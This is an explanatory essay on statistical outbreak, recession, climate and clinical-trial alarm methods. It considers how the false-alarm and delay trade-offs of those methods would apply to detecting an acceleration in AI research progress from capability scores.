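Alarms are hard to test on real data because nobody knows exactly when most outbreaks began. In *Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for the Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks*, Enki, Garthwaite and colleagues (2016) took twenty years of weekly English disease counts and separated the unusually high values from the ordinary ones. They then moved the high values forward by one year and added them back. This produced realistic data in which they knew where the outbreaks were.

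Across 959 infections, the original Farrington algorithm raised an alarm in 1.63% of weeks without an outbreak, and the two revised versions did so in 0.76% and 0.87%. A team monitoring all 959 would therefore get seven or eight false alarms a week instead of about 16. The revised versions also detected slightly fewer outbreaks, 51% and 53% compared with 57% for the original. All three versions detected about half of the outbreaks that lasted only a week and more than 80% of those that lasted seven weeks or longer.

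When the algorithms detected an outbreak that lasted under ten weeks, they took less than a week on average. That average overstates their performance because it excludes the outbreaks they missed. By contrast, *Adaptive Sequential Surveillance of Infectious Diseases Under Limited Sampling Capacity* (2026) defines the delay for an undetected outbreak as infinite, so a single miss makes the simple average infinite.

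*Evaluation and comparison of statistical methods for early temporal detection of outbreaks* (Bédubourg and Le Strat, 2017) compared 21 methods on simulated weekly series. The table shows six of them.

| Method | False-alarm rate per week | Outbreaks detected | Detected in first week | Alarm weeks with a real outbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revised Farrington | 1.0% | 43% | 34% | 58% |
| Original Farrington | 2.3% | 57% | 46% | 45% |
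| EARS C1 | 6.9% | 66% | 57% | 21% |
| EARS C2 | 8.5% | 68% | 57% | 25% |
| EARS C3 | 7.4% | 54% | 9% | 25% |
| CUSUM | 44.0% | 81% | 71% | 10% |

Most of these methods differ mainly in how they trade false alarms against speed. C3 is an exception because it is slower than C1 but no more reliable. The CUSUM's false-alarm rate is very high because Bédubourg and Le Strat used the software's recommended settings for every series, and ordinary control charts don't allow for overdispersion or seasonality. Salmon and colleagues built a CUSUM on top of a seasonal regression, tuned it to detect a doubling of cases, and kept the chance of a false alarm within a year below 10%.

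The last column depends on how common outbreaks are. In these simulations, outbreaks took up 6.2% of weeks. If they took up only 0.5%, then 9% of the weeks in which the revised Farrington algorithm raised an alarm would be outbreak weeks, instead of 58%.

Daily data allow faster alarms, but small outbreaks remain hard to detect. *Automated real time constant-specificity surveillance for disease outbreaks* reports tests with a week-long outbreak that added five patients a day. At a false-alarm rate of about 3% a day, the best method took two days on average to detect the outbreak and flagged only 58% of the outbreak days. Mathes, Lall and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating and implementing temporal, spatial, and spatio-temporal methods for outbreak detection*, added outbreaks of many shapes and sizes to New York City's emergency-department data. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the best of six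 methods for detecting changes over time found 19% of the simulated outbreaks.

English officials use a method called RAMMIE for daily data. *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection* (Noufaily, Morbey and colleagues, 2019) found that RAMMIE typically detected outbreaks two to three days before the revised Farrington algorithm. It also gave a false alarm about every 21 days, compared with every 53 for Farrington, so part of its speed came from a lower alarm threshold.

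In *Ensemble-labeling of infectious disease time series to evaluate early warning systems*, Hicketier, Bach and colleagues (2025) trained a machine-learning model to recognise the start of a wave in German COVID-19 data and compared it with the EARS C1 algorithm. At national level, the model took 1.5 days on average to detect a wave, while C1 took 4.7 days and detected only 56% of waves within five days. But the model raised an alarm on 20% of quiet days, compared with 1% for C1. At county level, where counts are smaller, both detected about the same share of outbreaks within five days.

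One remedy is to vary each method's limit and plot its average delay against its false-alarm rate, as *Improved Disease Outbreak Detection from Out-of-sequence measurements Using Markov-switching Fixed-lag Particle Filters* (2025) describes. Another is to fix the false-alarm rate first, as Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026) did with Singapore's COVID-19 counts in *A smoothing and bootstrap-based framework for early outbreak detection*. Their method corrects the counts for weekends and public holidays, then tests whether each case is causing more than one new case. It was modestly faster than EARS. In several outbreaks, EARS was almost as fast when it also used the corrected counts. Much of the gain therefore came from removing a known pattern in the reporting.

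Wang and colleagues also point out that EARS doesn't account for sample size. If an agency estimates the number of cases of a new virus variant from a sample of tests, EARS gives the same signal whether the sample was 50 people or 500. AI evaluators could make the same mistake if they plot survey results from 16 employees and from 130 employees as if they were equally reliable.

### Reports that arrive late

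The latest weeks in a disease series are always incomplete, because a case is reported only after a patient sees a doctor, a laboratory tests a sample and someone files the result. An agency that compares the reports so far with a complete baseline will see an apparent decline at the end of every series and may miss the start of an outbreak. Enki and colleagues dropped the last 26 weeks of their data for this reason, but an agency that wants early warning can't discard its most recent data.

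Nowcasting estimates the final count before all the reports are in. Suppose half of all reports arrive in the first week, 80% by the second and the rest by the third. If the agency has six reports for the current week, its nowcast is 6/0.5, or 12 cases. Doubling a count of six gives a standard error of about 4.9, compared with about 3.5 for a complete count of 12, so the nowcast is less certain. The agency therefore has to set a higher limit for nowcasts than for complete counts, or wait another week.

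A change in the delay can also look like an outbreak. If laboratories speed up and deliver 75% of reports in the first week, an agency that still assumes it has received half will estimate 50% more cases than there are. It can catch the error by checking old nowcasts against final counts, but in this example those take two more weeks to arrive. An AI evaluator who corrects public release dates for the time models spend in internal testing would need similar records, which companies rarely publish.

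According to *Individual and population level uncertainty interact to determine the performance*, nowcasting may also help when tests are unreliable, and an agency that adopts a new diagnostic test without adjusting its alarm limits may become worse at detecting outbreaks. METR's revision of its task set was comparable to adopting a new test.

### A few reporters who always report

Agencies can avoid some of these problems by collecting less data from better-chosen places. In a sentinel system, a fixed group of doctors or clinics reports every week using the same case definition. They see only a small share of all patients, but a rise in their counts can't come from more doctors joining. France uses data from such a network to set the regional threshold for declaring a flu epidemic. *Can epidemic detection systems at the hospital level complement regional surveillance networks* used the official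 epidemic dates to judge CUSUM alarms at a single hospital.

If 100 clinics each see ten flu patients a week and half of them normally report, the agency counts 500 cases. If news of an epidemic prompts another 25 clinics to report, the count rises to 750 even though no more people are ill. Ten sentinel clinics that report every week would count 100 cases both times. Their count has a standard error of about 10%, more than twice that of the agency's total, but chance errors are easier to allow for than a change in who reports. Surveying the same employees each time has the same advantage.

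The choice of sites can matter more than their number. *Allocating limited surveillance effort for outbreak detection* examined foot-and-mouth disease in livestock. When resources allowed 5% of sites to be watched, surveillance that used data on locations and network connections found four to five times as many outbreaks as surveillance that didn't. A fixed group of sites can still be unrepresentative, and its reports aren't always specific. A flu study in the review *Syndromic Surveillance* put the specificity of sentinel reports at 63%, compared with 75% for emergency-department visits.

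### Google Flu Trends

Google launched Flu Trends in 2008 to estimate flu activity from internet searches. *Social media*, a review of surveillance tools, describes how Google compared 50 million common search terms with the CDC's figures for flu-like illness, kept the 45 that matched best and combined them in a linear model. Initial reports put the model's accuracy at 97%. Its estimates came out one to two weeks before the CDC's figures, which are based on doctors' reports of the share of visits involving flu-like symptoms.

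In 2009 Flu Trends missed the first wave of the H1N1 pandemic in the United States. Google updated the model that September using data from the pandemic. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011) compared both versions with the doctors' reports and found that the new one followed the second wave better. But in the winter of 2012–13, Flu Trends greatly overestimated flu levels and put the peak three weeks late, according to *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation*. Google recalibrated the model again for the next season and stopped publishing estimates in 2015.

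Flu Trends estimated illness from searches, on the assumption that the relation between the two would stay the same. Suppose 1,000 ill people usually make 2,000 flu searches, so the model divides searches by two. In a winter with heavy news coverage, worried healthy people add another 1,000 searches. The model then estimates 1,500 ill people, 50% too many. More search data wouldn't help, because the error is in the divisor. Choosing 45 terms out of 50 million probably made the problem worse, since some will have matched past flu seasons by coincidence.

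Google recalibrated its flu model only after each error had already distorted its estimates. But doctors' reports arrived within two weeks and showed when the model was wrong, and AI companies have no check that fast. Code output and reported uplift are also quick substitutes for a slower measure, and their relation to research progress is changing as people give agents different work. A company may have to wait a year for enough capability scores to detect the change.

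### Real lead time from clinics and sewers

Some indirect data do give earlier warning. *Primary health care data-based early warning system for dengue outbreaks* (Santos-Silva, Florentino and colleagues, 2025) applied EARS to weekly counts of clinic visits for dengue and diseases with similar symptoms in all 5,570 Brazilian municipalities. Clinics record these visits before any laboratory result. Brazil's existing system recognises an outbreak when reported dengue cases over eight weeks pass a fixed rate. C2 with a 12-week baseline gave warning up to four weeks earlier for 48.5% of outbreaks when that rate was set at 100 cases per 100,000 people, and for 68.4% when it was set at 300.

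The higher figure is partly due to an outbreak taking longer to reach 300 than 100. Only 36.5% of the warnings matched an outbreak at the lower rate. The extra weeks may be worth checking three warnings to find one outbreak if a health department can do so easily, but perhaps not if it sends a full team each time.

Sewage measurements can also lead reported cases, because infected people shed virus whether or not they see a doctor. *Wastewater Monitoring During the COVID-19 Pandemic in the Veneto Region, Italy* used CUSUM charts to detect changes in virus concentration. Peaks in wastewater came 5.2 days before peaks in reported cases on average, and six days before peaks in intensive-care admissions. However, these leads were measured at the peak of a wave, and an early warning has to come when the wave begins.

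The lead time was much longer in a 2024 measles outbreak in Oregon. *Retrospective Analysis of Wild-Type Measles Virus in Wastewater During a Measles Outbreak* found the virus in sewage ten weeks before the first reported case. But that analysis came after the outbreak, so nobody received a warning, and without genetic sequencing the early virus can't be tied to the later cases with certainty.

Other studies found no dependable lead. *Methodic aspects of influenza and respiratory syncytial virus detection in raw wastewater* lists some studies with a lead of about ten days for flu or another respiratory virus, and more in which the lead was missing or differed between treatment plants. In one study, the sewage signal lagged behind ordinary flu surveillance by about a week. An agency therefore has to measure the lead locally, over several waves, before relying on it.

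### From signal to confirmed outbreak

Health agencies can tolerate alarms that are often wrong because an alarm only starts an inquiry. *Requirements and Implementation Challenges of Automated Outbreak Detection Systems* (vom Felde genannt Imbusch, Vietor and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 21 European countries, all of which said they would act on a signal. Staff typically verify the signal first, then investigate and assess the risk, and introduce control measures only if necessary. Noufaily and colleagues report that officials in England act on only a minority of statistical alarms.

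The investigators use evidence other than the data that triggered the alarm. They may look for duplicate reports, ask whether laboratories have tested more people, compare the genes of bacteria from different patients, or trace what the patients ate. In 2011, for example, German reports of campylobacter, a common cause of food poisoning, rose during an outbreak of a dangerous *E. coli* strain. Salmon and colleagues attribute the rise to doctors ordering broad tests for more patients with stomach illness. The German system recorded only positive results, so no algorithm could have detected the extra testing from the counts, but an investigator could have learned about it by phoning a laboratory.

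Separating the stages also lets the agency set a low alarm threshold for the first. If a third of alarms are right and each takes a day to verify, the agency spends three days of work per real outbreak and can still reserve food recalls for confirmed ones. It can also use the results to evaluate its system. Eleven of the 21 countries systematically collected feedback on what followed a signal, and eight of those used it for this purpose. How AI companies might divide their response in this way is part of the question of where to set the alarm threshold.

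### What AI evaluators lack

All 21 countries had at least three years of past data, and eight had twenty years or more. A company with six releases a year would take almost six years to collect the 35 baseline counts that the original Farrington algorithm needs, and over thirty years to collect the more than 200 in the revised version's baseline. AI progress also has no seasons, so there is no equivalent of comparing this May with the previous five Mays.

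Agencies also watch many series at once. An English epidemiologist who sees false alarms in hundreds of infections every year soon learns how much to trust an alarm. AI evaluators have only a handful of overlapping indices and perhaps one past acceleration, in 2024, to learn from. Outbreaks also end, and once counts return to normal, epidemiologists can estimate how large each outbreak was. A lasting acceleration in AI research would leave no later baseline for that comparison.

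Rarer diseases may be a closer comparison. *Effectiveness of dynamic epidemic intelligence networks for early detection and intervention*, a meta-analysis published in November 2026, estimated that surveillance systems detected 91% of outbreaks overall but only about 30% of Ebola outbreaks. The studies varied enormously, and Ebola often strikes where clinics and laboratories are scarce, so a lack of past data is only one possible reason for the gap.

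AI evaluators could adapt Enki and colleagues' test. They could take real models' deviations from a steady trend, add a steeper slope from a chosen date, and count how many releases pass before their method raises an alarm. Unlike Ho and colleagues' simulations, which used artificial noise, this test would keep the real record's outliers and uneven release dates. But Epoch AI's earlier analysis had only 17 record-setting models, so every trial would reuse the same few deviations, and the test would reveal little about kinds of error that haven't yet occurred.

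## Experience from recessions, global warming and clinical trials

Health agencies can test an alarm on data from hundreds of infections. But economists looking for a recession, climate scientists looking for faster warming and doctors running a drug trial usually have to decide from one short series of measurements, as AI evaluators do.

### A recession rule that worked until 2024

In 2019 The Hamilton Project, a US economic policy group, published a proposal by the economist Claudia Sahm to send households money automatically when a recession begins. The plan needed a trigger that anyone could calculate. Under the Sahm rule, a recession has begun when the three-month average of the US unemployment rate is at least half a percentage point above its low of the previous twelve months.

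The official announcement takes much longer. A committee at the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organization, decides when US recessions began and ended. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* lists the six starts it has announced since 1980. The announcements came four to twelve months after the economy's peak, 7.3 months on average. In 1991 and 2020 the recession had already ended by then, and in 2001 it was in its last month. The committee waits so that it won't have to change a date later, and it has never changed one it announced.

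The Sahm rule is faster. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Sahm Rule Trigger* (2024), it signalled all nine recessions since 1960 by their fourth month, with one false alarm in November 1976. *Has the Recession Started?* (2024) finds no false alarms between 1960 and 2022. The results may differ because the two used different versions of the unemployment data, and a small revision can move a reading across the threshold if it is already close.

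In July 2024 the three-month average of US unemployment was 0.53 percentage points above its low of the previous year, so the Sahm rule signalled a recession. Sahm doubted that one had begun, and NBER's *Business Cycle Dating* still gives February 2020 as the latest peak in economic activity. By October 2026 Sahm's *Sahm Rule Recession Indicator* was back at zero. The Congressional Research Service noted that about a third of the rise in unemployment came from people who had started or resumed looking for work. Unemployment usually rises because firms cut jobs, so part of this rise was unusual and harmless.

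The half-point limit also works poorly outside the data it was based on. *Recession Detection in Japan using Labor Market Data* (2026) found that the rule detected only 4 of 11 Japanese recessions. In older US data, the rule gives false alarms in 1934 and 1947.

*Learning to Detect Recessions from Pseudo-out-of-sample Tests* (Michaillat, 2025) shows how easily a rule can fit the past. Michaillat built 95,832 indicators from US unemployment and job vacancies, and 1,028 of them separated all 15 recessions since 1929 from normal times without error. To choose among them, Michaillat compared selection methods by using each to pick indicators from the earlier recessions and testing those indicators on the later ones. Picking the indicators with the earliest first warnings gave the worst results. Even the indicator that the best method would have used from 1995 to 2022 falsely signaled a recession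 during the 2023–24 slowdown.

More than a thousand rules fit 15 recessions perfectly, so far more will fit the one or two accelerations on record in AI. An evaluator can always find a rule that would have detected the 2024 change within a few months, but that success is weak evidence of how well the rule will detect the next change.

### Signals that later revisions change

Economic data also change after publication. Michaillat cites the 2001 recession, which didn't show clearly in the GDP figures available in January 2002. By the end of that year, revised figures showed three consecutive quarters of decline, and the recession looked unmistakable. According to NBER, today's figures don't show even two consecutive quarters of decline during that recession. An economist who tested a GDP rule on any one version of the data would get a misleading idea of how the rule performed at the time.

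Unemployment figures change much less after publication, but the US government still revises them every January. Sahm therefore publishes a version of the indicator that uses only the numbers available at the time. In July 2024, a downward revision of 0.04 percentage points in the gap would have cancelled the alarm.

Capability scores can also change after they are published. For example, adding a benchmark to the ECI can change the scores of models released years earlier. Evaluators should save every version of their index. Otherwise they can't test how their alarm would have behaved with the scores they had at the time.

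Michaillat reduces the problem by using unemployment and vacancies, which statisticians can count directly and seldom revise by much. The two series also come from separate surveys, one of households and one of firms. *Has the Recession Started?* combines them by taking the weaker signal, so a recession alarm requires both. If each signal crosses its limit by mistake in 5% of months and the errors are independent, both do so together in only 0.25% of months. Economists can then lower the limits and still have few false alarms. Michaillat reports an average delay in detecting recessions since 1960 of 1.2 months, compared with 2.7 for the Sahm rule.

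An AI company could require a signal from both a capability index and a randomized productivity experiment. Requiring a signal from two indices built from the same benchmarks would help much less, because a flaw in those benchmarks could push both indices over their limits.

### How large a warming surge must be

The world has warmed by about 0.2°C per decade since the 1970s, and a run of record years has raised the question of whether warming has sped up. *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet* (Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2024) looked for breaks in four temperature records that end in 2023. It found one around 1970 or a little earlier, but none since.

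In one record, HadCRUT, the best-fitting recent break was in 2012, when the warming rate rose 53%, from 0.019°C to 0.029°C a year. But Beaulieu and colleagues calculated that, with only eleven years of data after the break, the new rate would have had to reach 0.039°C a year to be statistically significant. They stressed that a surge could still have occurred.

Their results let us check the earlier scaling law. For two joined lines, the smallest detectable increase should be proportional to (1/T + 1/T₀)^(3/2), where *T* is the number of years after the break and *T₀* the number before it. The last column uses this formula, scaled to match the third row.

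| Start of surge | Data up to | Smallest detectable increase | Scaling law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 2024 | 67% | 63% |
| 2008 | 2024 | 75% | 74% |
| 2010 | 2024 | 84% | 84% |
| 2010 | 2030 | 58% | 58% |
| 2010 | 2040 | 39% | 40% |
| 2015 | 2024 | 133% | 137% |

The law therefore works well for a real series with correlated errors and an unknown break date. Climate scientists have to wait decades to detect a change in the rate of warming because yearly temperatures scatter around the trend by roughly 0.1°C, which equals about five years of warming. In the worked example for AI, the scatter was only two months of progress.

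### Subtracting the noise that has a known cause

Much of the scatter in temperature has known causes. One is El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific that raises global temperature for months. *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* (Vera-Valdés, 2026) estimates that a strong El Niño, with an index of 2, adds about 0.18°C, which is nearly as much as a decade of warming.

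Foster and Rahmstorf, in *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly* (2026), removed the effects of El Niño, volcanic eruptions and changes in the sun before testing for acceleration. They subtracted a smooth curve from the temperatures and estimated how the remaining ups and downs followed measurements of the three causes, allowing for a delay of some months. They then subtracted those effects from the original data. Because the smooth curve had absorbed some of the noise, they repeated the process four times.

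The tests did not reach 95% confidence on the original data up to 2024, but they exceeded 98% on the adjusted data in all five temperature records. The break in the warming trend came in 2013 or early 2014, and temperatures then rose by 0.34 to 0.42°C per decade.

The adjustment saved at least three years in two of the records, from NASA and NOAA. The adjusted versions were already significant with data that ended in 2022. Hausfather (2026), in *How not to detect warming acceleration*, found that without adjustment neither was significant in 2024, and both became significant only with the data for 2025. By the scaling law, halving the wait requires removing about 65% of the noise. The climate research centre CICERO claims a gain of that size in *Global warming on a steady course*, for a similar method meant to detect the effect of emission cuts.

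Critics mostly accept the idea but question how certain the result is. Lenssen (2026), in *How robust is our accelerometer?*, objects that Foster and Rahmstorf treated the adjusted temperatures as exact, although their estimates of the three effects contain errors. The tests therefore make the result look more certain than it is. Reschenhofer (2026), in *Remarks on the acceleration of global warming*, notes that every adjustment adds choices, such as which delays to use, and that someone who has seen the data can end up making the choices that give a significant result. Reschenhofer still concludes that warming has accelerated, but only from about 0.2°C to 0.25°C per decade.

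Others disagree about what the faster warming means. *Pace of global warming has nearly doubled since 2015, reveals study* (Tandon, 2026) quotes Beaulieu as saying that the acceleration "may prove temporary". The climate scientist Michael Mann sees no acceleration over the past ten years and attributes the recent heat spikes to El Niño. Foster and Rahmstorf acknowledge that they may not have removed all of El Niño's effect on 2023 and 2024.

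The size of the acceleration is much less certain than its existence. In *The kinematics of global warming*, Bennedsen and Vera-Valdés (December 2026) applied four methods to data up to mid-2026. They estimated the current pace of warming at 0.28°C per decade with a quadratic curve, 0.35 with a bent line, and 0.45 and 0.50 with two more flexible methods. Compared with the old pace of about 0.2, the acceleration factor could be from 1.4 to 2.5. If a policy required the pace to double, the estimates from the two more flexible methods would meet that requirement and the other two would not.

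AI evaluators also know some of the causes of their noise. Scores depend on a model's size tier, how much computing power it may use per answer and how long the company held it back before release. If such causes explained half of the variance in the earlier worked example, removing their effects would shorten the time needed to detect a doubling from 0.70 years to 0.56. Having twice as many releases would shorten it by the same amount.

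However, Foster and Rahmstorf had 900 months of data from which to estimate three effects. An evaluator with 17 record-setting models can estimate perhaps one or two, and should choose them before seeing the latest scores. Some adjustments would also remove part of the acceleration itself. For example, if AI helps a company train larger models sooner, subtracting the effect of model size hides that contribution. The evaluator could measure some effects separately, such as by running the same model with several computing budgets, instead of estimating them all from the trend.

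### The cost of looking again and again

Foster and Rahmstorf tested for acceleration mainly at the end of their data, but climate scientists have been checking for years. Vera-Valdés repeated the test for every month from 1990 to 2025, 432 times for each record, and corrected for the number of tests. The table gives the first month in which each record showed an acceleration, with El Niño and the sun accounted for.

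| Record | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| NASA | March 2016 | September 2023 |
| NOAA | May 2017 | July 2023 |
| ERA5 | December 2017 | July 2024 |
| HadCRUT | December 2019 | Not by the end of 2025 |
| Berkeley Earth | July 2023 | Not by the end of 2025 |

The correction delayed detection by six to seven and a half years. If the pace changed in 2013 or 2014, the uncorrected tests were right and detected the change much sooner, but nobody could have known in 2016 that they were right. Without adjustment for El Niño and the sun, none of the corrected tests found an acceleration.

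Medical researchers have studied this trade-off since the 1960s. Doctors running a trial want to look at the results before the end, because it would be wrong to keep giving patients a placebo once a drug has clearly saved lives. But each extra look makes it more likely that a drug with no effect will appear to work by chance. In 1969 the statistician Peter Armitage and colleagues calculated this risk for a trial that tests such a drug at the 5% level after each equal batch of patients. The chance of at least one false positive is 8% with two looks, 14% with five, 19% with ten and 25% with twenty. It grows more slowly than it would with independent tests because each look includes the earlier data, but it approaches 100% as the number of looks increases without limit.

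Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a solution in 1979 that requires very strong evidence at the start and relaxes the limit as data accumulate. At look *k* out of *K*, the difference between the groups has to exceed

limit = C × √(K/k) standard errors

For five looks and a total error of 5%, *C* is 2.04, and the limits are 4.56, 3.23, 2.63, 2.28 and 2.04 standard errors. The final limit is only slightly higher than the 1.96 for a single test at the end, so the trial loses little power.

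The Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial, which tested the drug propranolol, used these limits with seven planned looks at the data. The benefit was already above 1.96 standard errors at the second look, in 1979, but the limit was 3.86. It first crossed the limit at the sixth look, in October 1981, when the benefit was 2.82 standard errors and the limit was 2.23. The trial stopped about nine months early.

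O'Brien and Fleming's method requires researchers to fix the number and timing of the looks in advance. In 1983 Gordon Lan and David DeMets removed this requirement with "alpha spending", where alpha is the total chance of a false positive. Researchers decide beforehand how much of it they may have used by the time a given share of the data has arrived. For a one-sided test at 5%, a schedule that closely follows O'Brien and Fleming is

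error spent = 2 × [1 − Φ(1.96/√t)]

where *t* is the share of the planned information collected so far and Φ is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below the given value. By this formula, researchers have spent 0.01% after a quarter of the information, 0.6% after half, 2.4% after three quarters and 5% at the end. If they decide to add a look at 60%, where the schedule allows 1.1%, they can use the 0.5% that has become available since the halfway look.

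This flexibility suits AI releases, which don't arrive on a fixed timetable. In the earlier worked example, a new model arrives every two months and the date of the possible break is known. If an evaluator tests for a steeper joined line after each of the next five models, the first three readings provide only a quarter of the total information, because evidence for a steeper line builds up slowly at first.

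| Months after the date | O'Brien–Fleming limit | Average signal, doubling | Average signal, fivefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.5 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 2.2 | 8.9 |
| 6 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 15.0 |
| 8 | 2.3 | 5.5 | 21.9 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 7.4 | 29.7 |

The limits are all in standard errors. If the evaluator used the ordinary limit of 1.645 each time, the chance of a false alarm would be about one in six. With the corrected limits it is 5%, and the delay is small. A fivefold acceleration would usually trigger the alarm after four months. A doubling would trigger it within six months about two times in three, and within eight months almost always. These figures assume that the baseline is known exactly, and an uncertain baseline would lengthen all the delays.

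Monitoring for an acceleration has no planned end, unlike a clinical trial, so an evaluator could set a new error budget every year. A budget of 5% a year would mean one false alarm in about twenty years. A CUSUM controls the same risk by setting the average time between false alarms. With either method, the evaluator has to count every look at the data, including informal ones. If staff glance at the chart after each internal test and run a formal analysis only when the trend looks steep, the stated 5% is wrong.

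### Who sees the results first

Even with a statistical limit, someone has to decide whether to stop a trial. Most large trials of treatments for serious conditions have an independent data monitoring board, usually doctors and statisticians and sometimes an ethicist, none of whom has a financial stake in the outcome. The board sees the results for each group while the trial is running, but the company paying for the trial and the doctors treating the patients normally don't.

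This prevents several problems. A company that saw promising early results might want to stop the trial at a lucky high point, and one that saw poor results might change what the trial measures. Doctors who knew which treatment was ahead might stop enrolling certain patients. The board can also weigh evidence that the formula leaves out, such as side effects or the results of other trials. The board treats the limit as a guide and recommends whether to stop, continue or change the trial.

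In AI, by contrast, the company sees its scores first, chooses which analyses to run and decides what outsiders may examine. METR's review at Anthropic was a single investigation, and Anthropic could refuse METR's requests. A standing board would receive every score as it arrived, including those of unreleased models, and would apply an analysis plan written before the scores existed. It could prevent the company from quietly changing the breakpoint, the baseline or the list of models after seeing the result. The company would still see its own data, because its researchers need the scores to do their work.

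### Critical slowing down

All these methods detect a change after it has begun. Some ecologists and climate scientists hope to predict one by looking for "critical slowing down". A lake or an ice sheet that is losing stability may recover more slowly from small disturbances before it tips into a different state, just as a marble that has been pushed takes longer to roll back to the centre of a shallow bowl than a deep one.

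Slow recovery should leave traces in a series of measurements. Suppose a share φ of each deviation from the normal level remains at the next reading, and new random shocks have variance σ². The correlation between successive readings is then φ, and the variance of the series is

variance = σ² / (1 − φ²)

If φ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance becomes about four times as large. Researchers therefore look for rising correlation and variance before a tipping point.

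Short series produce many false positives. With *n* readings, the standard error of an estimated correlation is roughly √((1 − φ²)/n). If the true correlation stays at 0.3 and a researcher compares two periods of ten readings each, the estimate will rise by 0.3 or more about one time in four. Detecting a real rise from 0.3 to 0.6 with 80% power would take about 107 readings in each period. An AI company with six releases a year would need eighteen years of data before the rise and another eighteen after it.

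Judging the method only by systems that collapsed makes it seem better than it is. Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings showed in 2012 that a system can collapse by chance, without first losing stability, and still show the supposed warning signs, because the run of shocks that causes the collapse also makes successive readings more alike.

The theory may not apply to AI research at all, because it describes a system that keeps returning to a stable state, whereas AI capabilities keep rising. An evaluator would first have to subtract the trend, and subtracting the wrong trend creates correlation in what remains. If progress has already sped up and the evaluator subtracts a straight line, the latest scores will all lie above the line and look strongly correlated. The evaluator would then see an apparent advance warning of an acceleration that had already happened.

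## Choosing when to raise the alarm

How many false alarms an evaluator should accept in exchange for a faster warning depends on what each kind of mistake costs.

### A threshold from two costs

Let *p* be the probability that progress has really accelerated. C_false is the cost of acting when nothing has changed, and C_miss is the cost of doing nothing when it has. Acting then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, and doing nothing has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Acting is cheaper when

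p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If missing an acceleration is as harmful as raising a false alarm, a company should act once an acceleration is more likely than not. If a miss is four times as harmful, it should act at a probability of 20%, and if a miss is nineteen times as harmful, at 5%. The harm of a miss includes only what a response would have prevented, so an alarm that leads to nothing useful isn't worth raising.

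METR's interval for Anthropic's acceleration factor implied roughly a 40% chance that the factor exceeded 2. That is high enough to justify any response for which a false alarm would do less than two thirds as much harm as a miss.

The alternative to acting now is usually to wait for better evidence, so C_miss is the harm done by waiting. This harm can grow quickly if each new model helps to build the next. Suppose the first three months of delay after a real acceleration do as much harm as one false alarm. The table shows how the threshold falls with longer delays if each further quarter does the same harm, and if each does twice as much as the one before.

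| Wait for better evidence | Threshold, constant cost per quarter | Threshold, cost doubles each quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 50% | 50% |
| 6 months | 33% | 25% |
| 12 months | 20% | 6% |

The longer a company must wait for a clear answer, the more willing it should be to act on weak evidence. A company that will know more in three months can wait until it is fairly sure, but one that won't have a clear answer for a year should act on a small probability. Companies with little data may be tempted to wait for stronger evidence instead.

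### How much one alarm proves

The rule requires the probability that progress has accelerated, which an alarm alone doesn't provide. Suppose there is a 5% chance each quarter that progress accelerates. The company's test detects 60% of real accelerations in the quarter they begin and gives a false alarm in 5% of normal quarters. Over 1,000 quarters, the test would catch 30 of 50 accelerations and give about 48 false alarms in the 950 normal quarters. About 39% of its alarms (30 of about 78) would be correct.

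A quarter without an alarm lowers the probability of an acceleration from 5% to about 2%. If the company's threshold for acting is a probability of 20%, it should act on an alarm even though the alarm is probably false, but if the threshold is 50%, it should look for more evidence first.

The result depends heavily on the 5%, and there are few good sources for such a number. In a 2025 pilot survey, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 "superforecasters" (people with excellent records in forecasting competitions) how likely a threefold acceleration was before 2029. They defined this as effective computing power growing by as large a factor in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median answer was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

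This forecast is now out of date. By October 2026, METR thought that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled within a year, which is less than the survey's threefold acceleration but a large step towards it. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at over 60%. That is a different event from a threefold acceleration, but it suggests how high a prior could be.

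The next table spreads each forecast evenly over the quarters until the end of 2028 and applies the same test.

| Source of the prior | Chance per quarter | Probability after one alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2025 | 0.6% | 7% |
| Experts, 2025 | 1.7% | 17% |
| Worked example | 5% | 39% |
| Clark, 2026 | 8% | 52% |

With a threshold of 20%, people who held the first two views would ignore an alarm, and people who held the other two would act on it.

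The survey also showed which test results would change forecasters' minds. If AI outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the superforecasters' median forecast would rise from 8% to 18%, close to the experts' 20.5%. Better-than-human scores on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day, would hardly change either group's forecast, because many already expected models to saturate it by 2027. People learn little from a result they expect whether or not progress accelerates, so a test like that makes a poor alarm.

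### What a second indicator adds

The test in the example is 12 times as likely to raise an alarm after an acceleration as in a normal quarter (60% against 5%). If a second test is just as good and its errors are independent of the first test's, alarms from both are 144 times as likely after an acceleration as in a normal quarter. A second alarm then raises the probability of an acceleration from 39% to 88%. If the second test gives no alarm, the probability falls from 39% to 21%.

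Shared errors remove most of the benefit of a second test. Suppose both tests use similar coding problems, so that when one gives a false alarm, the other also does half the time. Suppose also that when one catches a real acceleration, the other catches it 80% of the time. After a first alarm, a second is then only 1.6 times as likely if the acceleration is real as if the first alarm was false, so it raises the probability of a real acceleration from 39% to 50%.

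Adding more tests of the same kind helps very little. If the errors of *m* equally noisy indicators have a correlation of ρ with one another, their average is as precise as the average of

m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With ρ at one half, ten indicators are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no number of them is worth more than two. A company would do better to add one measurement of a different kind than to add eight more benchmarks.

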